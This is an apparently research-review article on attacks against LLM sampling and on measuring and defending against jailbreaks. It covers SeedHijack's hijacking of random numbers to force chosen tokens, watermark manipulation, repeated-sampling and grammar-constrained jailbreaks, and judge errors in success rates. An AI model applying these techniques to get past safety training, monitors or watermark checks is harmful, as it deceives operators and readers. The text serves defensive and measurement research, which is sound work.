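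Mächtle and colleagues study this as a way to send hidden messages, using open-weight models on their own machines. No one seems to have published a demonstration that an outsider can predict the draws of a remote commercial service, which would be harder. If the service starts every request with a fresh, unpredictable seed, knowing the seed behind one reply would not help predict the next. If it uses one generator for everyone, other users' requests use up an unknown number of its draws.

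Predictable random number generators have caused security failures elsewhere in machine learning. InstaHide disguised private images so that others could train models on them. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) reports recovering the random seed from its implementation, which made it possible to undo part of the disguise. The implementation used the Mersenne Twister, a common generator not designed for security.

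### Replacing the source of randomness

*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SeedHijack, which assumes the attacker already has malicious code running on the server. The code arrives through a compromised software package, a route known as a supply-chain attack. It controls the random numbers that reach the sampler and can read the final token probabilities. Each token corresponds to a range of numbers, so the code can choose a token by supplying a number in that token's range.

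The attack succeeded in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, across nine combinations of temperature and top-p. A trial counted as a success only if every token in the output matched the intruder's chosen text. The attack also succeeded in all 180 trials on each of four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which had undergone various kinds of alignment training.

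These rates mainly confirm that the code worked. Once the intruder chooses the number, success follows from the way the sampler selects tokens. Refusal training cannot prevent this because it changes only the probabilities. The trials measured exact token matches and used no judge, so they show that the intruder can dictate text, but not that an aligned model would then answer a harmful request by itself. If the refusal training were shallow, forcing a few opening words would probably be enough to make the model answer, as with a prefilled reply.

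You et al. attribute the two failures to target tokens with probabilities below about one in ten million, whose ranges were too narrow for the computer's number format. One failure occurred with top-p at 0.9. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so any token that survives this threshold has a probability of at least 0.1/50,000, or two in a million. The filter had therefore probably removed the target. If so, truncation can block the attack, although You et al. report that it has no effect.

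They also state that the Mersenne Twister is the default generator in several widely used frameworks, including PyTorch and vLLM. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) write in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that PyTorch instead uses Philox, a generator built from a cipher deliberately weakened for speed. Mächtle and colleagues also name Philox as vLLM's generator, but list the Mersenne Twister for llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Transformers commonly runs on PyTorch, so these descriptions conflict unless PyTorch uses different generators on different kinds of processor.

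In SeedHijack, the intruder overwrites the generator's output instead of predicting it, so the choice of generator matters less than the sampling method. The attack is designed for samplers that use a single number to select each token. According to Mächtle and colleagues, vLLM instead draws a separate random number for every candidate token and compares the candidates. The published attack would need changes to work there, though an intruder with the same access could presumably make them.

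A more serious objection is that this intruder, whose code controls the sampler and sees the probabilities, could return a different token without tampering with the randomness. You et al. argue that SeedHijack is stealthier because it leaves the weights, the prompt and the probabilities unchanged, but so does returning a different token. SeedHijack would have an advantage only against a monitor that compares each token with the recorded random number, since the two would agree.

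The forced text may still look suspicious. If the intruder forces ten tokens that each had a probability of 0.001, the sequence had a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and anyone with the model can calculate this from the text. You et al. list perplexity monitoring, which looks for improbable text, among the checks that SeedHijack evades, but they report no experiment that tests this.

### Tampering without seeing the probabilities

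A random number generator doesn't normally receive the token probabilities, so an intruder who controlled only the generator could make a model's text repetitive or erratic but could not reliably choose its words. Dahiya and colleagues studied a setting in which controlling the generator is enough.

Dahiya and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an input will not change a classifier's answer. The software adds random noise to the input many times, counts the classifier's answers, and calculates how large a change the classifier can tolerate. The calculation assumes that the noise is normally distributed. The researchers distorted the noise by altering one bit in every 64 that the random number generator produced. The resulting certificates overstated or understated the classifier's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator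 still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency.

In this case, tampering with the generator gives the intruder a false certificate, which would otherwise be hard to get. The certificate looks like an ordinary one, and the intruder needs no access to the classifier. SeedHijack's intruder needs more access and produces text that anyone can read.

### The attack on watermarks

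You, He and colleagues (2026), in *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, apply the idea to watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text from a particular model. The best-known scheme uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green and a red list at each step, and raises the logits of the green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and calculates

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N \gamma (1 - \gamma)}}$$

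where *g* is the number of green tokens in a text of *N* tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A high score means that the text contains far more green tokens than chance would produce.

The intruder wants the model to use certain words, such as brand names, in text that still carries the watermark. A reader who checks for the watermark would then attribute the words to the model's owner. In 2,000-token texts from Qwen2-7B, the attack raised the z-score from 22.99 to 55.61. The share of tokens from the intruder's list rose to 61.5%, compared with 22.1% in ordinary text.

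The paper gives γ as 0.5, but with that value even a text made entirely of green tokens would score only 44.7. Its scores and green shares are consistent if γ was 0.25, so the paper seems to misreport the setting. If so, the attack raised the share of green tokens from about 47% to 79%.

This attack goes beyond replacing random numbers and changes the model's output distribution directly, although You, He and colleagues present it as an attack on the generator. The published algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the intruder's chosen words before the sampler draws a token. For the score of 55.61, the intruder also knew the watermark key and promoted only words on the current green list. Without the key, the score rose only to 26.29.

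They also report that none of six statistical detectors flagged the text, but it is unclear whether this holds for the highest-scoring text. Their description of the detector test with the key gives a score of 25.55, while the accompanying table lists the increase that corresponds to a score of 55.61. The detectors examined only the text, so the result does not cover checks on the server's software.

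### Cryptographic and quantum randomness

A cryptographically secure generator is designed so that nobody can feasibly predict its next number from the earlier ones. With a long, secret seed, it would prevent the prediction that the Mersenne Twister allows. It would not stop an intruder who replaces the generator itself. You, Yang and colleagues concede this, and recommend instead a quantum random number generator, which derives its numbers from measurements of quantum noise.

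SeedHijack succeeded in all 100 trials with the compromised software generator and in none with quantum numbers. The median delay per token rose by 0.6%, although the slowest 5% of tokens took considerably longer. The test did not include an uncompromised software generator. The attack fails once the sampler stops using the intruder's numbers, whatever replaces them, so the result does not show that the replacement needs to be quantum.

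Quantum hardware also leaves the original weakness in place, because ordinary software still fetches the numbers and passes them to the sampler. An intruder who can alter that software can substitute other numbers. In the tested version, the device generated 50 million numbers in advance and the server read them from a file on disk. Anyone who could read the file would know the future draws, and anyone who could change it could choose them.

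You, Yang and colleagues argue that operators could detect tampering by continuously running NIST's randomness tests on the device's output. However, Dahiya and colleagues' altered generator passed NIST tests. The tests would also miss any substitution made after the point where the operator checks the numbers.

The proposed quantum defence is even less convincing for watermarks. You, He and colleagues report that it lowered the z-score from 55.61 to 21.65, close to the normal value, but acknowledge that an intruder could still insert the code that changes the probabilities. Sampling from altered probabilities gives altered text on average, however good the random numbers are. They argue that the intruder could no longer match the chosen words to the green list. But the detector has to rebuild that list from the key, so the list must come from a reproducible generator, and an intruder with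 the key could rebuild it too.

Protecting the software itself addresses replacement more directly. Code signing lets an operator confirm that a package is the one its developer released, but You, He and colleagues point out that it doesn't reveal a backdoor already present when the developer built the package. With a deterministic generator, the operator can also assign each request a seed from outside the server. A second machine with independently built software can then recompute the draws and check whether they produce the tokens the server returned. Numbers from a quantum device can't be recomputed, so this check would require a trustworthy record of every number the device produced.

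## What attack success rates do and do not show

Most of the evidence about decoding and jailbreaks is attack success rates, a term researchers use for several different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the requests, the attacker's resources, the definition of success, and the rule that turns several attempts into one verdict per request. If any of these differs between two studies, the attack with the higher rate may not be the stronger one. They compare ignoring such differences to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

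### A best-of-392 rate and a one-shot rate

A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies only the decoding settings. For each request, they sampled eight replies under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 replies in all. A scoring model picked the reply that looked most harmful, and a judge decided whether it was a success. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate was 0.89. For comparison, they ran GCG for 500 steps on each request and judged one reply to the final prompt, which gave a rate of 0.31. They concluded that their own attack was more effective.

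The first figure is essentially the rate of success within 392 attempts, and the second is the success rate for a single attempt. If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of success, all 392 fail with probability $0.99^{392}$, or about 0.02, so the attack succeeds on that request 98% of the time. A 0.56% chance of success for every reply to every request would be enough to produce a rate of 0.89.

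Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, taking one reply to each of 392 suffixes from its search. Beyer and colleagues later found that 50 attempts doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that GCG would gain a lot from this change.

### Decoding settings without repetition

Huang and colleagues also claimed that some decoding settings by themselves make a model more vulnerable. Monteuuis and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a hypothetical jailbreak that succeeds 10% of the time at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1.

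Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the experiment to separate the effect of the decoding settings from that of repeated sampling. They used the same 49 settings and 100 requests but sampled 49 replies to each request under each setting. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original study had stopped at 1.0. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate within 49 attempts rose with the temperature, *k* and the top-p threshold.

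The two rates can diverge because the settings change how the chances of success are spread over the requests. Suppose there are 100 requests:

| Temperature | 20 easier requests | 80 harder requests | One attempt | 49 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 | 20% | 20% |
| High | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.05 | 20% | 94% |

At the higher temperature, attacks succeed less reliably on the easier requests but can succeed on the harder ones. These changes cancel out in the one-shot success rate, but 49 attempts are enough to succeed on most of the harder requests. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly found that as the temperature rose, the probability of success fell for many requests, while for more requests it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero.

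They conclude that decoding settings don't raise the success rate by themselves, and that the gain comes from combining high-entropy settings with many attempts. Their results on the 13B model support this, but on Llama 2 7B Chat the success rate for a single attempt rose more clearly with temperature. Park and colleagues measured an increase from 2% to 20% between temperatures 0 and 1, which would be another exception if each request got only one reply. In Beyer and colleagues' comparison, single sampled replies succeeded no more often than greedy ones, which supports the conclusion.

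The settings still matter to an attacker who repeats a prompt, because under greedy decoding 49 attempts would add almost nothing. However, when Chouldechova and colleagues used top-k with *k* = 1, which should be equivalent to greedy decoding, the same prompt occasionally got different replies. They suspect the cause was splitting the model across several graphics processors and using low-precision arithmetic.

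### Plain requests as a baseline

If repetition alone can produce a high success rate, a new attack needs to beat plain requests repeated as many times. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on eight models and counted success within about 50 attempts, but they sampled only one reply to each plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of the same 160 requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0, without any jailbreak, and got a success rate of 0.83. In the original comparison, the best attack reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others stayed below 0.6.

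However, the figure of 0.83 is weak evidence of danger. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests are barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate the OpenAI policy behind that category. Chu and colleagues had measured a success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat with single plain requests. A temperature of 2.0 also tends to make text incoherent, so the judge may have counted some incoherent answers as successes.

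Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on the same model with 50 AdvBench requests and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% when scored with a list of refusal phrases and 50% when scored by a language model judge. The list counts any reply without a listed phrase as a success, and some replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The 50% figure is more credible but also uncertain, because the judge used published scoring instructions with a different model from the one their designers had validated them on.

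The number of attempts can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that embeds it in a fictional story. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it was allowed up to 25 replies per request and the story attack was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, its success rate was 50 points lower. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

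### How judge errors change the rate

Let α be the true probability that a reply is harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it counts as successes. With one reply per request, the expected success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rate}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

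Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models for which α is 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate. On the first model, the judge accepts 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, so the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. On the second, the judge accepts 76% and 16%, so the expected rate is 0.46. The first looks 14 percentage points worse, although the models are equally safe.

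With the first pair of error rates, a model that never gave a harmful reply would still have a success rate of 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same pair to show that judge error inflates low rates and deflates high ones. The two errors cancel out when α is 0.75. Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to correct the result:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

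Measuring an automatic scorer's error rate requires people to label a sample of replies from the same model and attack, because the rate varies between models and attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, it succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a list of refusal phrases and 2.7% according to a language model judge. They examined 50 replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The list counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help the attacker.

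Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. According to a language model judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful, so it flagged about 17% more replies than the human reviewers did. Three general-purpose language models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies, though 81% to 94% of the replies they flagged were harmful. The least sensitive model would have counted about 7% as many harmful replies as the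 reviewers did.

Software faults can have a similar effect. *Depth, Not Breadth* warns that HarmBench's evaluation program counts a reply as safe if the call to the judge fails. An outage at the judge's provider would then make the model look safer without causing an error message.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts, as they could in BOA's searches. Zhang and colleagues had two automatic judges score the same 310,000 replies, and the judges agreed on 87.6% of them. But in one test on Gemma-2-9B, with 100 replies to each of 100 requests, one judge found at least one success for 41 requests and the other for 99. The second judge tends to flag replies that only repeat the harmful request.

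Correcting for the judge's false positives can change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N jailbreaking had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. This makes sense if the attack stops at the first flagged reply. With several flagged replies to the same request, it is more likely that at least one is harmful, so the paper recommends continuing to sample after the first.

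### When a hundred attempts are really one

A rate for success within N attempts also rests on the assumption that the attempts differ in the way an attacker's would. Zhang and colleagues repeated a fixed prompt at temperature 0, so their attempts did not differ in this way.

The comparison was between random text changes, which produced 100 different prompts per request, and an attack that rewrites the request as computer code. The code attack uses a fixed template, so it produced only one prompt per request, and its hundred replies were close to repeats of a single attempt.

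The share of individual replies that succeeded was still a valid measurement, but the rate of success within 100 attempts was not. Reading the replies one by one would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues checked 95 sets of results and found it in every set where a fixed template had produced the prompts. Raising the temperature for only one attack would have made the comparison unfair in a new way, so they raised it to 1 for both attacks and repeated all the tests.

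Their check divides the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts and takes the median over all requests. After the repair, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests. They recommend treating a low value as a warning, not proof of an error, because a model that always refuses in similar words also produces one. In one later set of tests, such refusals lowered the median to 0.79.

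Counting distinct replies would also help readers of other studies. Nguyen and colleagues list a fixed seed of 0 among their settings for Llama 2. Taken literally, this should have made all 100 replies to a request identical. The replies must have varied, because the success rate under the refusal list rose from 0% to 100%, but a count would show how much.

### Calculating rates from stored replies

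Researchers who have stored many replies can calculate success within any smaller number of attempts without sampling more. Suppose that a request has *M* stored replies, of which *k* are successes. Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability that *N* replies, chosen at random from the *M*, include at least one success:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose *N* failures divided by the number of ways to choose any *N* replies. The overall rate is the average of this probability over all requests.

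If one of 100 stored replies is a success, a random selection of 50 includes it half the time, so the formula gives 50%. An alternative is to estimate *p* as 0.01 and calculate $1 - 0.99^{50}$, which is about 39%. With independent attempts, the formula is correct on average, while the alternative tends to be too low. The stored counts can also be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. In a random ordering of the replies, the first success comes on average at position $(M+1)/(k+1)$, which is about 25 for three successes in 100.

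The method can't go beyond the number of stored replies, so larger numbers require a forecast such as Feng and colleagues'. The formula also produces a result when the stored replies are a hundred copies of one reply, so it must be used with the check on distinct replies.

### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of success rates are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. They also found that readers can seldom correct a rate afterwards without detailed records. Their recommendations, together with those of Nguyen and colleagues, Gao, and Zhang and colleagues, suggest that a report should include:

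- the requests, with a reason to think that answering them would be harmful;
- the decoding rule and its settings, including how the software chooses the seed;
- the number of replies per request that could have counted as a success, and the rule for combining them;
- the one-shot rate and the rate within N attempts, next to the same figures for the plain request;
- the judge's error rates against human labels, for each model and attack;
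- the share of distinct replies, and the number of successes for each request.

Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives prompt injection success rates by number of attempts. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every test case had a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, eight independent attempts would have reached 79%, so the risk must be concentrated in some of the cases. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

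Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the results of one of the card's prompt injection tests. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

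OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also reports jailbreak results for different numbers of attempts. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Attackers can adapt over several conversation turns, which makes the test harder than repeating a fixed prompt. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards added to the public product, so the results are for the model alone, not the whole service.

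For prompt injection, the same card gives a per-query average, with GPT-6 Astra resisting 99.79% of indirect attacks. This average does not determine the risk from repeated attempts. Between 0.21% and 19% of attacks could succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts, depending on how the successes are spread over the attacks.

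## Defences and how they fare against repeated attempts

A defence can make each attempt much less likely to succeed and still do little against an attacker who tries a hundred times. Defences act at four points: the model's probabilities, the decoding rule, the controls that customers can set, and the checks around the model. Many studies test defences with one reply per prompt, which is weak evidence of how they fare against repeated attempts.

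### SafeDecoding

Training that extends refusal beyond the first tokens, such as the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, changes the model's probabilities permanently. SafeDecoding, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes them while the model is writing. It runs the original model alongside an "expert", the copy that they trained further on refusals. At each protected step, the software does the following:

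1. It lists the *k* most probable tokens of each model and increases *k* until the two lists share at least *c* tokens. It discards all other tokens.
2. It gives each shared token *x* a score that combines the original model's probability *p* with the expert's probability *p′*:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

3. It rescales the scores to sum to 1, and the usual decoding rule picks a token.

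Xu and colleagues set *c* to 5 and α to 3. They protect only the first two tokens, because protecting every token would slow the model down and could make it too cautious. The original model generates the remaining tokens with greedy decoding.

With α at 3, the score equals 3*p′* − 2*p*. Suppose an adversarial prompt has made "Sure" the reading-club assistant's most likely opening, and both models list the same four tokens:

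| Token | Original model | Expert | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| "Well" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| "No" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The formula can produce negative scores, which the software replaces with zero or a tiny number. A token keeps a positive score only if the expert model gives it more than two thirds of its original probability. On harmless requests, the two models mostly assign similar probabilities, so the scores stay close to the original probabilities.

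The SafeDecoding defence reduced the success rates of six attacks on Vicuna-7B from 40–100% to 0–9%. GCG's rate fell from 100% to 4%. On Llama-2-7B, no attack succeeded on more than 4% of requests with the defence. The defence added 7% to the generation time per token on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, fell by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama-2.

These success rates come from checking replies for a list of refusal phrases, so a reply that first refuses and then complies would count as safe. Xu and colleagues describe this failure, which occurred in 31 of 250 replies. Their second measure, a harm rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4, can detect such replies, and its averages on Vicuna were also low, between 1.08 and 1.44.

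The main tests used greedy decoding, so they don't show what an attacker would gain by repeating a prompt. When Xu and colleagues switched to top-p sampling, attacks succeeded more often as the threshold rose, because the sampler could draw harmful tokens that the defence had made less likely.

SafeDecoding did worse against a later attack. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 77% to 60% on Llama-2-7B and from 76% to 35.5% on Llama-3-8B. The researchers optimised the prompts on Llama-3-8B without tailoring them to SafeDecoding. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and searches for prompts that defeat it, would be a harder test, but no one seems to have published one against SafeDecoding.

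*SafeInt* (2025) reports such a test of its own defence, which alters the model's internal representations. GCG and AutoDAN searched for prompts directly against the defended Vicuna, and a GPT judge counted at most 6% of the replies as successes. The same paper found that SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 5.21 to 4.84, a loss of 7%, whereas Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 1%.

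Other methods continue to monitor a reply after its opening. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes one that adds a safety score for every token and removes risky candidates at each step. TrajGuard's own method tracks the model's hidden states as it generates text, without training another model. Such monitoring could in principle catch a reply that refuses and then complies.

### Randomising the settings or the system prompt

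Xu and colleagues suggest choosing α and the number of protected tokens at random to hinder attacks designed against SafeDecoding. Security engineers call this approach moving target defence, in which a system keeps changing so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

Randomisation prevents exact replay, but it can help an attacker who retries. Suppose an operator has ten suitable configurations, all with greedy decoding, and a prompt works under two of them. If the operator picks one configuration at random and keeps it, the prompt has a 20% chance of always working and otherwise never works. If the operator picks a new configuration at random for every reply, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89%. Against repeated attempts, randomisation helps the operator only if it lowers the average chance of success.

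*FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) describes a defence that picks the temperature, top-k, top-p and reply length at random for each request. The defence also rotates system prompts that ChatGPT has rephrased. It cut the average success rate of four attacks from 33% to 15% on an uncensored Llama-2 model and from 9% to 3% on Vicuna-7B. On the other three models, the attacks almost never succeeded even without a defence.

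Random settings don't seem to have caused the improvement. In a separate comparison on the uncensored model, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average with random settings and 50.5% with one fixed setting. Against the full defence, they succeeded 14.5% of the time. As published, the algorithm gives less weight to settings that produced refusals, the opposite of what a defender wants, so the system prompts probably caused most of the improvement.

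These figures are unreliable in other ways. Chen, Guo and Yan used Xu and colleagues' attack prompts but measured GCG's success rate on undefended Vicuna at 8%, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 100%. Chen, Guo and Yan's results with SafeDecoding are almost identical to their results with no defence, which suggests their copy of SafeDecoding wasn't working. They also did not measure success within N attempts.

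*Jailbroken* (2023) reports on three attacks on GPT-4 at temperature 1, with five replies to each prompt. Single replies were harmful 74% to 84% of the time, and the attacks ranked in the same order as under greedy decoding. The success rate was 97% when one harmful reply to any of the three attacks counted as a success.

Changing the model itself does more to prevent replay. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes LLM salting, which the security company Sophos developed. Many companies deploy the same model, so an attacker can prepare prompts once and use them everywhere. Salting trains each company's copy to refuse with a different pattern of internal activations. Vörös collected 300 GCG prompts per model that always worked on the original. After salting, their success rate was 2.75% on Llama-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B, with no measurable loss on a test of general knowledge. Changing only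 the system prompt left the success rate at roughly 40% to 60% on Llama-2-7B.

The experiment measured only the replay of stored prompts. An attacker with access to a salted model could search for new ones, and Vörös does not report how hard that would be.

An operator could also make replies less random. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) treats each reply as leaking information about what the attacker wants, such as a hidden system prompt or a way past a refusal. The more each reply leaks, the fewer queries the attacker needs. The study lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and the top-p threshold from 0.95 to 0.5 on seven models, and concludes that the diversity of replies governs the risk. Strict settings therefore hinder repeated attempts, but they also make a successful prompt easier to reuse.

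### Controls that providers have withdrawn

Providers can also stop customers from changing how the model decodes. Anthropic's documentation gives the clearest record:

| Control | Change | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature together with top-p | Only one of them from Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Fine control over variety |
| Prefilled replies | Not accepted by Claude 4.6 models (from February 2026) | A guaranteed opening |
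| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | The choice between consistent and varied replies |
| Forced tool use | Not accepted by Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Fable from September 2026) | Certainty that the model will call a tool |

AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives 16 April 2026 as the launch date of the model that dropped the sampling settings.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling replies to enforce data formats such as JSON, skip introductory remarks and keep a character consistent in role-play. These models no longer accept prefilled replies, which rules out prefill attacks on them. Customers now have to describe the format in the system prompt or use structured outputs, which restrict the reply to a specified format. They can still ask for a particular opening, but the model may not use it.

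A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine. Customers can still allow or forbid tools on the two newest models in the table, but Anthropic no longer lets them require one. Forced tool use resembles a prefilled reply because the customer determines how the reply starts, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for removing the option.

For some accounts, Anthropic also returns an error if the customer changes conversation text that comes before one of the model's earlier reasoning steps. The customer can continue by removing that reasoning from the conversation.

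Log-probabilities are more useful to attackers than seeds because log-probabilities guide prompt searches. An attacker who wants another sample can ask again without setting a seed. Developers lose more than attackers when seeds are unavailable, because seeds help developers reproduce faults.

A provider that fixes a moderate temperature denies attackers the extra success that Chouldechova and colleagues measured over many attempts at high temperatures, but attackers can still sample repeatedly at that setting. Such restrictions don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model.

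Attackers can still misuse some forms of structured output, which remains available. A grammar for program code allows only tokens that fit the rules of a programming language, so the model cannot refuse in ordinary sentences. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) proposes training the model to answer requests for malicious code with harmless decoy code. The researchers tested this defence against an attacker who knew about the decoys and tightened the grammar up to ten times after seeing the replies. The attacker's success rates on three small models rose little, and in some cases fell. A grammar that excluded the decoys would also exclude much of the code the attacker wanted.

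### Safety verdicts that change with each attempt

A provider can also check requests before the model answers them. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues tested several such checks against repeated attempts. SAGE, a published defence, instructs the model to assess the request before responding, so the model writes its verdict and its answer in one reply. Zhang and colleagues compared it with LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate classifier that blocks requests it labels harmful.

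They sent 100 HarmBench requests 100 times each at temperature 1, disguised as a programming task. The disguised prompt for each request stayed the same. On Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| Defence | Single attempts without a harmful answer | Requests lost within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 of 100 |
| LlamaGuard | 95.6% | 10 of 100 |

LlamaGuard let through about 19 times as many harmful answers as SAGE, but on slightly fewer requests. Of the 10,000 attempts, about 444 succeeded against LlamaGuard and about 23 against SAGE. That is about 44 successes for each request on which LlamaGuard failed at least once, compared with roughly two for SAGE. LlamaGuard usually let those few requests through, while SAGE rarely failed.

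This pattern makes sense if SAGE's verdict is a random draw. Suppose a check approves a harmful request 5% of the time, and the model then gives a harmful answer half the time. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.025. If the model draws a new verdict each time, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.5)^{100} \approx 0.92$$

If the check instead approves the same 5% of the requests every time and blocks the rest, the average one-shot rate is also 2.5%, but the attacker can never succeed on more than 5% of the requests.

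The two percentages in the table describe the whole system, including the model's own refusals. LlamaGuard itself blocked 92.5% of the attempts. That share does not correspond to a whole number of requests, so its verdict must have varied between attempts on at least one request. SAGE blocks nothing by itself, and all its refusals come from Gemma. The difference between 12 and 10 lost requests is too small to rank the defences.

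### Removing the randomness

To see how much SAGE's losses depended on sampling, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test at temperature 0. This makes both the verdict and the answer greedy, so a fall in success could come from either. They therefore ran the same comparison without a defence. They also included LLM Self Defense, in which the model checks its finished answer in a second call, and SelfDefend, in which a separate model at temperature 0 checks the request. Each cell gives the number of requests lost at temperature 1, then at temperature 0:

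| Model | No defence | SAGE | LLM Self Defense | SelfDefend | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 88 → 43 | 21 → 13 | 9 → 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 58 → 31 | 21 → 17 | 10 → 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 97 → 77 | 20 → 16 | 9 → 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | not tested | 18 → 15 | not tested |

On Llama 3.1 8B, SAGE's losses fell by 73% and the undefended model's by 14%, a difference of 59 percentage points. For SAGE on Gemma, Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the differences were 76, 82 and 29 points. For SelfDefend, they were 25, −5, 8 and 2 points, in the order of the table.

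On the three smaller models, SAGE depended on sampling more than SelfDefend did, by more than chance would explain. On the largest model, the gap was 27 points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 60, so it is unclear which defence depended on sampling more. SAGE's own difference on that model was 29 points, with an interval from 3 to 52, which is evidence that its verdict added randomness, but not that it added more than SelfDefend's did.

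SelfDefend's verdict comes from a separate model that always runs at temperature 0, so changing the main model's temperature cannot affect it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the size of SAGE's effect is the real finding. SAGE's extra fall was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large as the undefended model's fall.

The researchers recommend keeping the check separate from the answer and making it deterministic. LLM Self Defense, which runs its check in a second call to the same model, was less sensitive to temperature than SAGE on all three models tested. This supports separating the check, but the two defences also differ in their instructions and in what they check, and the experiment doesn't isolate which difference caused the result.

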